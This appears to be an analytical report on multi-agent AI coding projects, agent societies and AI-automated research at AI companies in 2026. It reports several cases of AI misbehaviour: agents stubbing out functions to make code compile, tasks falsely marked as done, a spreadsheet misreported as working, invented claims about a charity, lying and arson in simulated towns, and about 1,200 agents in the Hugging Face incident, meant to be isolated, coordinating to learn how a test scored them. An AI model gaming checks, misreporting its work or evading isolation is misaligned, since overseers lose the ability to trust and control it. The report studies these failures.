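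OpenAI has trained some models alongside other agents, and the CooperBench project has released a fine-tuned open model called "cooperator". But better training may help single agents as much as groups. Any coordination training the later GPT Sol models had didn't make subagents more valuable on the hard tasks that Lyu and colleagues used.

Epoch AI also assumed that most economically valuable tasks can be divided into parts that share little context, though it acknowledged that this was an open question. It named coding as a prominent example of work where the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks. The later results on whole programs are not encouraging on that point, but they come from runs that lasted hours, not months.

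The failures of prompted teams in 2025 are a poor basis for forecasting when collectives will work, because a team's success could jump after one round of training instead of following a steady trend. Results on CooperBench changed enough between January and May to show that the January result was not a lasting limit on teamwork.

The same results count against Vanzyl's view that existing models only needed a better arrangement. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026) compared ten arrangements of agents building a messaging app. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 97 out of 100 in its best arrangement, while Qwen3.6-Flash, a much weaker model, scored zero in all ten.

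*AI 2027* fits these experiments better, because its collective appears only after OpenBrain has trained capable agents to coordinate. But the scenario discusses only briefly how hard that training could be. A pair of coding agents finishes a task in four minutes and a test scores the result, so a company can repeat the exercise many thousands of times. A month-long research project is much slower to repeat and often has no such test.

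## Agent groups observed over days, weeks and months

Several companies have left groups of agents running for days or weeks and published what happened. The most impressive results are copies or translations of existing software, where a program could check most of the work. Groups in open-ended settings have run longer but lost a lot of time to poor memory, vague goals and shared mistakes. These are case reports, so they can show that something is possible but not how often it works.

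### Cursor's browser

Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding tool, had agents build a web browser from scratch in January 2026. At first it gave every agent the same role and let them claim tasks in a shared file that only one agent could edit at a time. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that twenty agents got only as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting for the file. The agents also avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes, since none of them was responsible for the whole project.

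Cursor then separated planning from coding. As Lin explains in *Towards self-driving codebases*, a root planner was responsible for the whole goal and passed parts of it to subplanners. Each worker agent worked on one task in its own copy of the code, then sent back a report that included any doubts or unexpected findings. The system ran for about a week without human intervention, with hundreds of agents working at once. It made 10 million tool calls and wrote over a million lines of code.

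The agents worked for a week without help, but people still corrected the project's course between runs. The first version's design could not have grown into a full browser, which Lin blames on the original instructions. Agents told to implement web standards put a lot of work into features that hardly anyone uses. Some also relied on outside libraries for parts they should have written themselves, so the instructions for a later run listed the libraries they couldn't use.

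The project also gives some evidence on whether errors build up. When Cursor required every saved change to be free of errors, a single typo could stop the whole group, because many agents tried to fix it at once. Cursor therefore let small errors stand until another agent fixed them. Lin says the error rate stayed small and steady, but gives no figures. In a later run, a major reorganisation left the code badly broken, but the agents had it working again within a few days. This doesn't fit a model in which one failure ends the project.

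The browser did run outside the company. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, the blogger Willison (2026) mentions screenshots from his own trial. But Fortune (2026) called the browser buggy and incomplete, and Lin later conceded that it "fell far short of polished software". Another Cursor project took over three weeks to move the company's own code from one web framework to another. The result passed automatic tests but still needed careful review.

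### A database from an 835-page manual

Cursor's later attempt to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database, went much better. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes how the company gave a redesigned group of agents the 835-page SQLite manual and asked them to rebuild the database in the programming language Rust. The agents had no internet access, original code or tests. Cursor scored their work with a test suite they didn't know existed, made up of millions of queries with known answers. After four hours, the four combinations of models Cursor tried passed between 73% and 85% of the suite, and all of them later reached 100%.

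With the same models and the same four hours, the old system scored between 11% and 77%. One of its runs, with the model Grok 4.5, made 68,000 commits (saved changes) in two hours, about 70 times the new system's pace. Most of this work was probably wasted, because the run also produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts before Cursor paused it. The new system had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours. Many of Cursor's fixes were rules for working together. Planners must keep any two subplanners from deciding the same question, a neutral agent settles merge conflicts, and the agents keep a short shared guide for the next agents to start.

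This supports Vanzyl's position more than the laboratory comparisons of teams and single agents did, because the improvement came from the arrangement and not from the models. But the models were far more capable than those of April 2025. Cursor also redesigned the system after the old one struggled with SQLite, so some of the gain may not carry over to other tasks.

The runs cost between $1,339 and $10,565. In the cheapest run, a strong model did the planning and a much cheaper one wrote the code. Lin concludes that a large project needs the strongest model for only a few steps, such as first dividing up the work and making the main design decisions.

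### A compiler with a reference program

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini had 16 agents work for two weeks on Anthropic's C compiler, from February 2026. (A compiler turns source code into a program that a computer can run.) The agents had no orchestrator. Each one claimed a task by creating a small text file, worked in its own copy of the code and merged the result. A fresh session then took over.

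This is close to the scheme that failed at Cursor. It may have worked here because each task had its own file, so agents didn't have to wait for a shared one. The agents also had a ready supply of tasks, since each could pick a different failing test.

The group spent just under $20,000 and wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build Linux. The agents got badly stuck along the way because building Linux is one large task, so they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. To get them moving again, Carlini wrote a test program that compiled most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with an established compiler called GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If Linux then worked, the fault wasn't in the new compiler's share of the files. If it didn't, the test program could compile more files with GCC to narrow down the cause. This let each agent look for a different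 bug in different files.

A person solved the group's worst coordination problem. Carlini didn't assign daily tasks, but he put most of his effort into tests and feedback, adding new tests when he saw the agents make mistakes. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so he set up stricter automatic checks.

The compiler passes 99% of most standard test suites, but it still relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 computers, and the code it produces is less efficient than GCC's even when GCC's optimisations are all turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several such faults and didn't fully succeed. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who earlier worked on the LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Lattner also thought that automating implementation makes design and stewardship more important.

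### The port of Bun

Bun is a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, moved it from the language Zig to Rust, which automatically rules out many memory errors. The original had 535,496 lines, according to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). The port took 11 days and about 50 workflows (scripted loops that hand out work to agents), with around 64 Claude agents running at the peak. Sumner mostly used an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

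He began by discussing with Claude for three hours how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He tested the guide on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the new code, two reviewed it, and one applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case they caught code that compiled and looked plausible but would have freed memory that another part of the program was still using.

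None of the translated code worked at first. The agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, then the failing tests, until the whole test suite passed on six platforms. Sumner watched the workflows for most of the 11 days and changed their instructions when something went wrong. Two minutes into the full translation, agents began to disrupt each other's work with version-control commands, so he banned those commands. Later, some agents made code compile by replacing faulty functions with empty ones, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

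The test suite makes over a million checks, and nobody removed or skipped a test to make the port pass. The port still caused 19 known regressions (faults in things that had worked before), all of which the team has fixed. Willison (2026) independently confirmed that the Rust version ships inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so it is in wide use.

Sumner thinks that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, or 36 work-months. Even if his estimate is ten times too high, one person would have needed more than three months. The agents' work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, compared with about $900,000 for 36 work-months of human labour at the $150 an hour METR used. The Bun port doesn't seem to be a fluke, because Anthropic reports that individual developers there moved ten code packages to new languages within a month, although this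 evidence also comes from the company that sells the model.

### Why existing tests help so much

An existing test suite is the kind of good checker that mattered so much in the calculations for 100 subtasks. It also helps divide the work, because each failing test is a task that an agent can pick up. A reference program such as GCC is even more useful, because it gives the right answer where nobody has written a test.

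Few month-long projects come with good tests or an earlier program to compare results with. A research group usually has no such program and has to decide for itself whether a surprising result is a discovery or a mistake. Carlini warns that even with good tests, it is easy to see them pass and wrongly assume that the job is done.

The browser, the compiler, the database and the port of Bun also recreate something that already exists, and people had settled what it should do long before the agents started. The models' training data probably included a lot of code for browsers, compilers and databases, and cutting off internet access during a run doesn't remove what the models learned from it.

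### The AI Village

AI Digest, an initiative that tracks what AI can do, has kept a group of agents together for more than a year in a project called the AI Village. Each agent has its own computer and can use a group chat, email and shared documents. Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside observer, reports in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that it began with four agents running for two hours a day and has grown to 27 running for eight. People set most of the goals. Each goal lasts one to three weeks, so the group has not spent months on any one project.

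In the first week of December 2025, the agents' goal was to forecast the future of AI. The organisers asked them to write down probabilities and at least one scenario, and to think alone before comparing forecasts. AI Digest's *Forecast the abilities and effects of AI* (2025) describes the week in a summary written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and warns that the summary may contain errors.

The agents made their forecasts quickly but had trouble putting them together. On the first day, each agent wrote between 11 and 37 predictions. On the second, they revised some after news that a cheaply trained Chinese model had matched GPT-5. When they then tried to combine everything in shared documents, text was duplicated and links stopped working. On the third day, GPT-5 spent 79 minutes trying to remove one invisible character from a spreadsheet script while other agents waited. On the last day, several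 agents got the deadline wrong, and GPT-5.1 reported that the spreadsheet worked when four others couldn't open it.

Six agents published their own forecasts, but most of the group never got a working spreadsheet. Like the coding pairs in CooperBench, they had more trouble combining their work than doing it. Software made for people caused some of the trouble. DeepSeek-V3.2, which had only a text interface, joined late but published its forecast while others were still struggling with buttons and menus.

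Kozobarich describes other causes of lost time that faster or cleaner software wouldn't fix. After every 40 actions, an agent has to decide what to save to its memory file, and when the file gets too long, the agent summarises it. This process tends to preserve conclusions better than the doubts about them. An agent may then repeat work it has forgotten, or trust a check that it never did properly. The agents also write many notes for their successors, but rarely go back to read them.

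Agents also had trouble telling when they had finished. When they got a tool for asking people to do physical tasks, they took five minutes to turn a proposed scavenger hunt into a worldwide project with buried time capsules, environmental sensors and events across 24 time zones. The project collapsed because it had grown too large. At other times the agents stopped too soon, so the organisers added an automatic reminder for idle agents.

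Agreement between agents could make a mistake worse. The group once spent a day looking for a document that didn't exist, and when people told them so, the agents treated the correction as an attempt to mislead them. In another project, they offered charities a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits. Heifer International politely turned it down, but by the end of the campaign, agents were telling people that the charity used it to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

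Meyerson and colleagues suggested mixing different models to make errors less alike. The Village mixes models from several companies, but its agents read and repeat each other's claims, so their errors don't stay independent for long.

### Emergence World

The agents in Emergence World had no shared project, only a simulated town to live in. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, ran five such towns with ten agents each for 15 days, which they describe both as real-time and as simulated days. The agents had more than 40 places to visit and over 120 tools, some of which worked only in certain places. They kept diaries, read live news, voted on rules, and could die if they ran out of energy. The towns had the same rules and roles but used different models:

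| Model in the town | Agents alive after 15 days | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 332 votes, 98% of them in favour; no violence, theft or arson |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Crimes kept increasing throughout |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Violence and arson; all dead within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few crimes, but no votes and little coordination |
| A mixture of the four | 3 | Many votes but little agreement; crimes rose quickly, then levelled off |

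Akkil and colleagues argue that long runs reveal behaviour that short tests of single models miss. Their best example is that agents running on the same model behaved differently depending on which other models were in their town. In the Grok town, 4.6% of the agents' actions broke the explicit rules, compared with 0.4% for Grok agents in the mixed town. For Claude agents, the rate rose from zero in the Claude town to 0.04% in the mixed town, but that was only three actions. The count of crimes also did not include lying. The Claude town had the most confirmed lies, including 18 in which an agent asking for help claimed to have no credits left when it still had some.

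Three agents in the mixed town spent several days preparing to welcome a new agent that never appeared. Their town hall had marked the proposal to create it as carried out. A short test would probably not show how much work can follow from one false record. Two Claude agents in the same town did more useful long-term work, writing a series of papers that built on each other. On day 12, one of them published predictions to score later.

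However, the towns diverged within the first week, so a one-week test would have shown much of the difference. Crime in the mixed town may have levelled off because the agents grew more restrained, but most of them had also died, which left fewer to commit crimes. The published figures come from one representative run per town, using cheaper models rather than each company's best.

### Always-on agents

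Several companies now sell agents that keep working while the user is away. Hunt and colleagues list SpaceXAI's Grok Bot, released in August 2026, and Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots, both released in September. A dot has its own cloud computer and browser. It can wake itself up and pass work to other background agents, but it needs the user's approval for actions. At launch, each user could have only one dot.

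There is little evidence so far on how people use persistent agents. Hunt and colleagues cite a report of one account that ran about a hundred of them at a cost of over a million dollars a month. That is more than $10,000 per agent, or about $14 for every hour of the month, which would be cheap for an agent that does skilled work the whole time but not for one that spends most of the month waiting. In Hunt and colleagues' case study of their own system, three of the 16 tasks that agents delegated failed, but the records listed all three as done. The length of time an agent has been running is therefore poor evidence of how much work it has done.

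### Unplanned coordination at Hugging Face

METR's August investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 700 joined a common effort. Copies of a model had difficulty in the games of Yuan and colleagues, which they played without exchanging messages. Communication seems to remove much of that difficulty, even when nobody has designed a structure for the group.

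The attack lasted about three days, and METR judged that its main aim was to find out how a test scored the agents. It doesn't show whether such a group would hold together for months, change its plan when results contradicted it, or cope with a goal where success is hard to recognise. The number of agents that joined is also a poor measure of how many did anything useful.

### Length, number and absence of direction

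| Run | Agents | Elapsed time | What humans still did | Check on the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cursor's browser | Hundreds at once | About a week | Wrote the instructions and revised them as the project developed | Compilation by the agents; people tried the browser |
| Cursor's SQLite rebuild | Cursor gives no total | More than four hours | Set the goal, built the harness, reviewed the code afterwards | Hidden test suite |
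| C compiler | 16 | Two weeks | Wrote tests and added more as faults appeared | Test suites and comparison with GCC |
| Port of Bun | About 64 at the peak | 11 days | One engineer supervised and changed the workflows | Existing test suite, agent reviewers, use in products |
| AI Village forecasting week | At least nine | Five days, about four hours a day | Set the goal and the deadline | Organisers will score the predictions later |
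| Emergence World | 10 per town | 15 days | Designed the town and its rules | Logs of behaviour; no task to check |
| Hugging Face incident | About 1,200, of which 700 joined | About three days | Set up the test, but not the group | Investigations afterwards |

Published successes are a selected sample, because a company whose agents never finished anything has little reason to write about it. Carlini and Cursor did disclose failures. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler when Carlini tried them, and he described the project in detail once Opus 4.6 wrote one that could build Linux. Cursor left GPT-5.6 Sol out of its SQLite comparison after that model went into "runaway spirals".

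Dozens of agents ported Bun, a project of the required length, but under close supervision. The C compiler was probably long enough too, since 100,000 lines would take most people many months, but a person had to keep improving the tests. Hundreds of agents worked on Cursor's browser for a week without intervention, but they never finished it. The Hugging Face group was larger and had even less direction, but it lasted only days. The Village and Emergence World had little day-to-day direction, but neither completed a project that would have taken a person months.

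The SQLite rebuild comes closest to all three. SQLite's manual runs to 835 pages, so rebuilding the database would probably take a skilled person months. If so, a group of agents has already finished a month-long project without direction along the way. But nobody has timed people on the same task, and Cursor had only glanced at the code it published. The hidden tests covered the answers to queries, which are only part of what people need from a database. The manual also specified in detail what the agents had to build, while a research group would have to work much of that out as it went.

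## Records of agent work inside AI companies

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have begun to publish figures on how well agents do work assigned by the companies' own researchers. This work is messier than rebuilding a database from its manual because it often lacks a full specification or tests. By October 2026, agents at OpenAI could complete a little under half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI, mainly AI that assists people. None of the three companies has published how long a group of its agents can keep a project going alone.

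### Success rates at OpenAI

OpenAI published its first account in September 2026 and an update on 18 November. The update gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents completed tasks on their own:

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These measurements are looser than METR's because OpenAI only estimated how long the tasks take humans. For the September account, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Leaving those tasks out probably makes the agents look better at research than they are, since it is often hard to tell whether a research result is right. Naam notes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that OpenAI updated its method for November, so the two accounts may not be directly comparable.

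Tasks in the September account also counted as successful if a researcher had stepped in. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had at least one such intervention. OpenAI announced at the same time that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But OpenAI's definition of an intern includes working under human direction, so the announcement doesn't mean the agents can work alone for days.

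Success depends heavily on the kind of work. The figures below come from OpenAI and from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*:

| Kind of work | Unaided success |
| --- | --- |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

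For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Agents do best at monitoring or explaining systems and worst at building them.

This spread makes the rise since March harder to interpret. OpenAI warned that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). In an invented example, agents always succeed on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks. If monitoring grows from a tenth of the tasks to four-tenths, overall success rises from 30% to 47%, even though the agents haven't improved.

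From January to August, researchers' use of agents grew notably for technical help and for monitoring runs, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates. This shift may have raised the overall success rate even if the agents did not improve. However, OpenAI also saw researchers delegate longer and more high-level tasks, which would hide some real progress if those tasks were harder than others of the same length. Running new models on the tasks researchers delegated in March would separate progress in the models from changes in the tasks.

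### More agents, but mostly human ideas

The amount of agent work has grown much faster than the success rates. In May, OpenAI's agents ran for about four hours per researcher each calendar day. By October, they ran for about 46 hours (5.7 eight-hour days), equivalent to nearly two agents running around the clock. Most researchers run at least four agents at their busiest moments, so much of the work seems to come in bursts.

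The median researcher's agents cost more than $600 a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers. A person's eight-hour day costs $1,200 at METR's figure of $150 an hour, so the median researcher's agents now cost about twice as much as the researcher's own labour. The top tenth of researchers by usage each used at least $23,000 worth of agents a day.

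Researchers also seem to rely on the agents for help they used to get from colleagues. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for people whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. This evidence is anecdotal, but it doesn't depend on a classifier.

Researchers have handed over much less of the planning. Through August, high-level planning made up very little of the text agents produced. When OpenAI asked who had supplied the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, researchers in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with all of them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the November account, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. Infobae reports that one credited Codex with key insights, while another said an idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later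 training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

One pretraining researcher thought they were better than the agents at judging which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this would remain true for long. A collective has to choose its own experiments, so whether agents catch up in this judgment matters more than another few points of success at monitoring.

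### How much work Claude leads

Anthropic measures how much of its research is done by AI, regardless of task length. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved.

AL3 and AL4, the two levels below full autonomy, matter most here. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AI "collaborates" at AL3, meaning it can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. A fully autonomous AL5 system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, then develop, test and deploy a solution by itself.

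Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and that none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5. Roughly two-thirds of the work was therefore at AL3, one level below what counts as leading.

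The border between AL3 and AL4 is a matter of judgement, so a slightly more generous reading of "most of a task" could move a lot of work into AL4. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) notes that the company acknowledged the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. A constant bias in the ratings wouldn't produce a jump from under 1% to 26%, but it could make both the jump and the August level look larger than they are.

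The index also doesn't measure how long Claude leads for. A person could break a project into a hundred short tasks, let Claude lead each one and decide after every result what to do next. The index would then show Claude leading nearly all the work, even though the person had directed the project throughout.

In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any moment on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The company hasn't said how many of them were working together. Software screens every action before it happens. It blocked about one in 47,000 actions, and about 50 cases a week reach a person. That is very little human attention for so many agents, but the screening checks for dangerous behaviour, not for research mistakes such as a badly designed experiment.

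### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI, nine at Google

Naam's figure of 16 minutes for the 80% horizon at OpenAI is part of a wider argument that AI companies' own data contradict forecasts based on benchmarks. Google published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model in autumn 2026, from which Naam reads an 80% horizon of about nine minutes. Google's chart covers a single period, so it can't show whether the horizon is growing.

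Naam calculates that benchmark-based estimates of time horizons are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. These ratios imply benchmark horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google. Both horizons come from a rule of thumb rather than from METR's measurements. The rule is that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR's 80% figure for Claude Mythos Preview was about three hours, which is 11 times Naam's figure for OpenAI, though the agents at OpenAI in October were probably more capable than that model.

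OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. Suppose the tasks in its two groups take a person about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale. Drawing METR's logistic curve through each pair of success rates then gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure at 80% matches Naam's partly by luck, because his uses adjusted data and this one doesn't. This calculation also extends a curve far below the two groups it comes from. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Naam's claim that real work is falling further behind the benchmarks is therefore much stronger at 80% than at 50%.

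If the 50% horizon doubled every five months, it would reach a work-month around spring 2029, two years later than the date implied by METR's chart, where it doubles every four months. The 2029 date is weakly supported because it is based on only two months of data and requires more than six further doublings.

Differences in human speed could explain a large part of Naam's gap. METR's testers are new to each task, and an expert in the same area may be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume such an expert, a task that OpenAI estimates at 16 minutes could take METR's testers 160 minutes. The gap would then shrink from a factor of 33 to about 3, which is less than two doublings of the horizon. But OpenAI says only that it estimated the time "a human" would take, and ten times is the top of the range for how much faster an expert may be.

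This explanation also makes the benchmark less encouraging. If the forecast is about agents that do a month of an expert's work, those 167 hours could correspond to more than a thousand hours on METR's scale.

Ambiguous tasks can also lower the measured 80% horizon, because some may be impossible to fulfil. If a fifth of researchers' requests were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time. On the rough October curve, removing a tenth of the tasks as impossible raises the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 26, and removing a fifth raises it to 44. Naam has already adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and says the uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much. An autonomous collective would also run into broken tools and badly worded tasks, with no researcher to fix them, so a forecast shouldn't remove all of these failures.

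The changing mix of tasks could bias the trend in either direction, for the reasons OpenAI gave. For example, researchers who trust the agents more may give them messier work that still takes a person 16 minutes, and the 80% horizon could then stay flat while the agents improved.

Naam's multiple of 33 is probably too high an estimate of how much worse agents do on real work, because it combines an extrapolated benchmark with human times that may not be comparable. His broader point is more convincing. Agents can sometimes do half a day of research work, but they still fail too often on quite short tasks for a researcher to stop checking them.

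### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

An agent can speed up research even if it isn't reliable on its own. METR looked for such a speed-up at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November.

thezvi, a newsletter that quotes the report at length, lists what Anthropic provided. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of computing power and training efficiency, staff numbers, code output, spending on agents and internal surveys. It also interviewed about 15 members of staff. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive.

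METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). An earlier Anthropic document for the model Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

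METR judges from this and its other evidence that Anthropic is now improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3x or 3x. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, again with a lot of uncertainty.

That share allows a rough estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI. If Anthropic's pace went from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2. AI would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 / 1.2). Replacing the 2 with METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 gives a speedup of about 1.2 to 2.1 times.

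Infobae also reports two weaknesses in the index. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate the improvement in real work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

Staff gave a much higher figure for their own productivity. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated this as very weak evidence. It had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

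A twelvefold gain for individuals could mean a twofold gain for the company. By Amdahl's law, if AI made 55% of the work twelve times faster and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast. The unchanged part would include waiting for experiments and deciding what to try.

OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what share of their team they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and their answers give a more modest estimate. The median was 40%. If the other 60% with agents could do as much as the whole team without them, the agents would make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The question was hypothetical, but it at least made people weigh the agents against something they value.

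According to METR's report, Anthropic staff said that AI speeds up work mainly by assisting people, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would play a larger role soon. If a company can double its pace while people still direct the work, faster AI progress could arrive before autonomous collectives do. In *AI 2027*, too, AI speeds up OpenBrain's research before its agents run themselves.

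Outsiders can check only part of this. METR wrote a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, but he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

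Anthropic commissioned the review as it prepared to sell shares to the public, so it may have had an interest in appearing to progress quickly. But Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR takes no payment for such work, though companies give it access to models. According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Its members also disagreed about some of the evidence, so the figure of two is better read as the centre of a range than as a measurement.

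### Spending and catching up

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam summarises, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much of the gain came from AI.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. This rules out one way that spending could have been the cause, but a company can also spend more on experiments, data and staff. METR had figures on several of these, but because of the redactions, readers can't judge how well it accounted for them.

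Spending and AI help also overlap, since companies have to pay to run agents. The fourfold rise in agent use by OpenAI's median researcher between August and October was an increase in both. But acceleration from bigger budgets should fade when budget growth slows, while acceleration from more capable agents could continue.

Naam also argues that Anthropic started behind the leading models, so much of its faster progress came from catching up. Progress at OpenAI partly supports this. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch index. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's recent pace is therefore only 1.17 times as fast, although its researchers also rely heavily on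 agents.

The comparison is rough because the two periods overlap, OpenAI's version of the index may differ from the public one, and METR's baseline starts earlier, in March 2024. But if heavy use of agents were enough to double a company's pace, OpenAI's models should probably show a larger effect by now. The lower half of METR's range, from 1.3 to 2, fits both companies better than the upper half.

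### From delegated tasks to one long project

Researchers at these companies now delegate a great deal of work to agents, and the amount is growing. A project that takes a month of work is still much longer than the tasks in OpenAI's headline figures. It would consist of 28 six-hour parts. If agents succeeded on each part 35% of the time, as they did in October on tasks of four to eight hours, their chance of completing all 28 correctly on the first attempt would be practically zero.

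A group of agents could retry the failed parts. If the attempts were independent and a checker could perfectly tell success from failure, the group would need 80 attempts on average. A company that runs thousands of agents could make that many. But OpenAI hasn't published how often a second attempt succeeds where the first one failed, so the agents may be unable to do some parts however often they retry.

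The published figures also don't include the rate at which agents report success on work that is wrong. TechRadar writes that agents often need close supervision because work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take a lot of work to correct. OpenAI's classifier assesses a task after a researcher has had the chance to notice such mistakes. In a group without people, another agent would have to notice them before the next part of the task built on the result.

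Records of human intervention are more useful for this forecast. In the first half of 2026, people stepped in on over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. At that rate, a work-month project would need a person in at least 14 of its 28 parts, even if every part eventually succeeded. A steady fall in interventions per work-month would be good evidence that autonomous collectives were getting close. A rise in the number of agents wouldn't be, because they may all be working on separate tasks.

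## Models of how fast the change could go

Forecasts of a fast change depend on a feedback loop in which agents speed up AI research, the research produces better agents, and those agents speed it up further. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project forecast, because of METR's findings at Anthropic, that AI would probably be able to take over AI research in 2027. Economists who modelled the same loop thought it was still too weak to keep accelerating by itself, but their conclusion depends on two numbers that nobody has measured well.

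### Why each doubling might take less time

If each model does more of the work of building the next, as Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, new models arrive sooner and sooner, and the time horizon won't keep doubling at a constant rate. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 20% less time. All of them together take:

4 + 3.2 + 2.56 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.8) = 20 months

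The horizon would pass every finite length within 20 months. If each doubling instead took a constant four months, the horizon would double only five times in that period and would always remain finite.

The difference is small for near targets and large for distant ones. The table starts from Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, and its last row uses the constant-hazard estimate for 99% reliability.

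| Target | Doublings needed | Constant four months | Each doubling 20% shorter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work-month at 50% | 3.4 | Spring 2027 | Early 2027 |
| Work-month at 80% | 5.75 | Early 2028 | About June 2027 |
| Work-month at 99% | 9.5 | May 2029 | Late summer 2027 |

Doubling times could also get shorter without any feedback. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* mentions a common argument that an AI that has learned to plan and correct itself over several weeks should manage several months too. A reader objected that junior programmers who can finish a multi-week feature are not necessarily ready to guide a million-line project.

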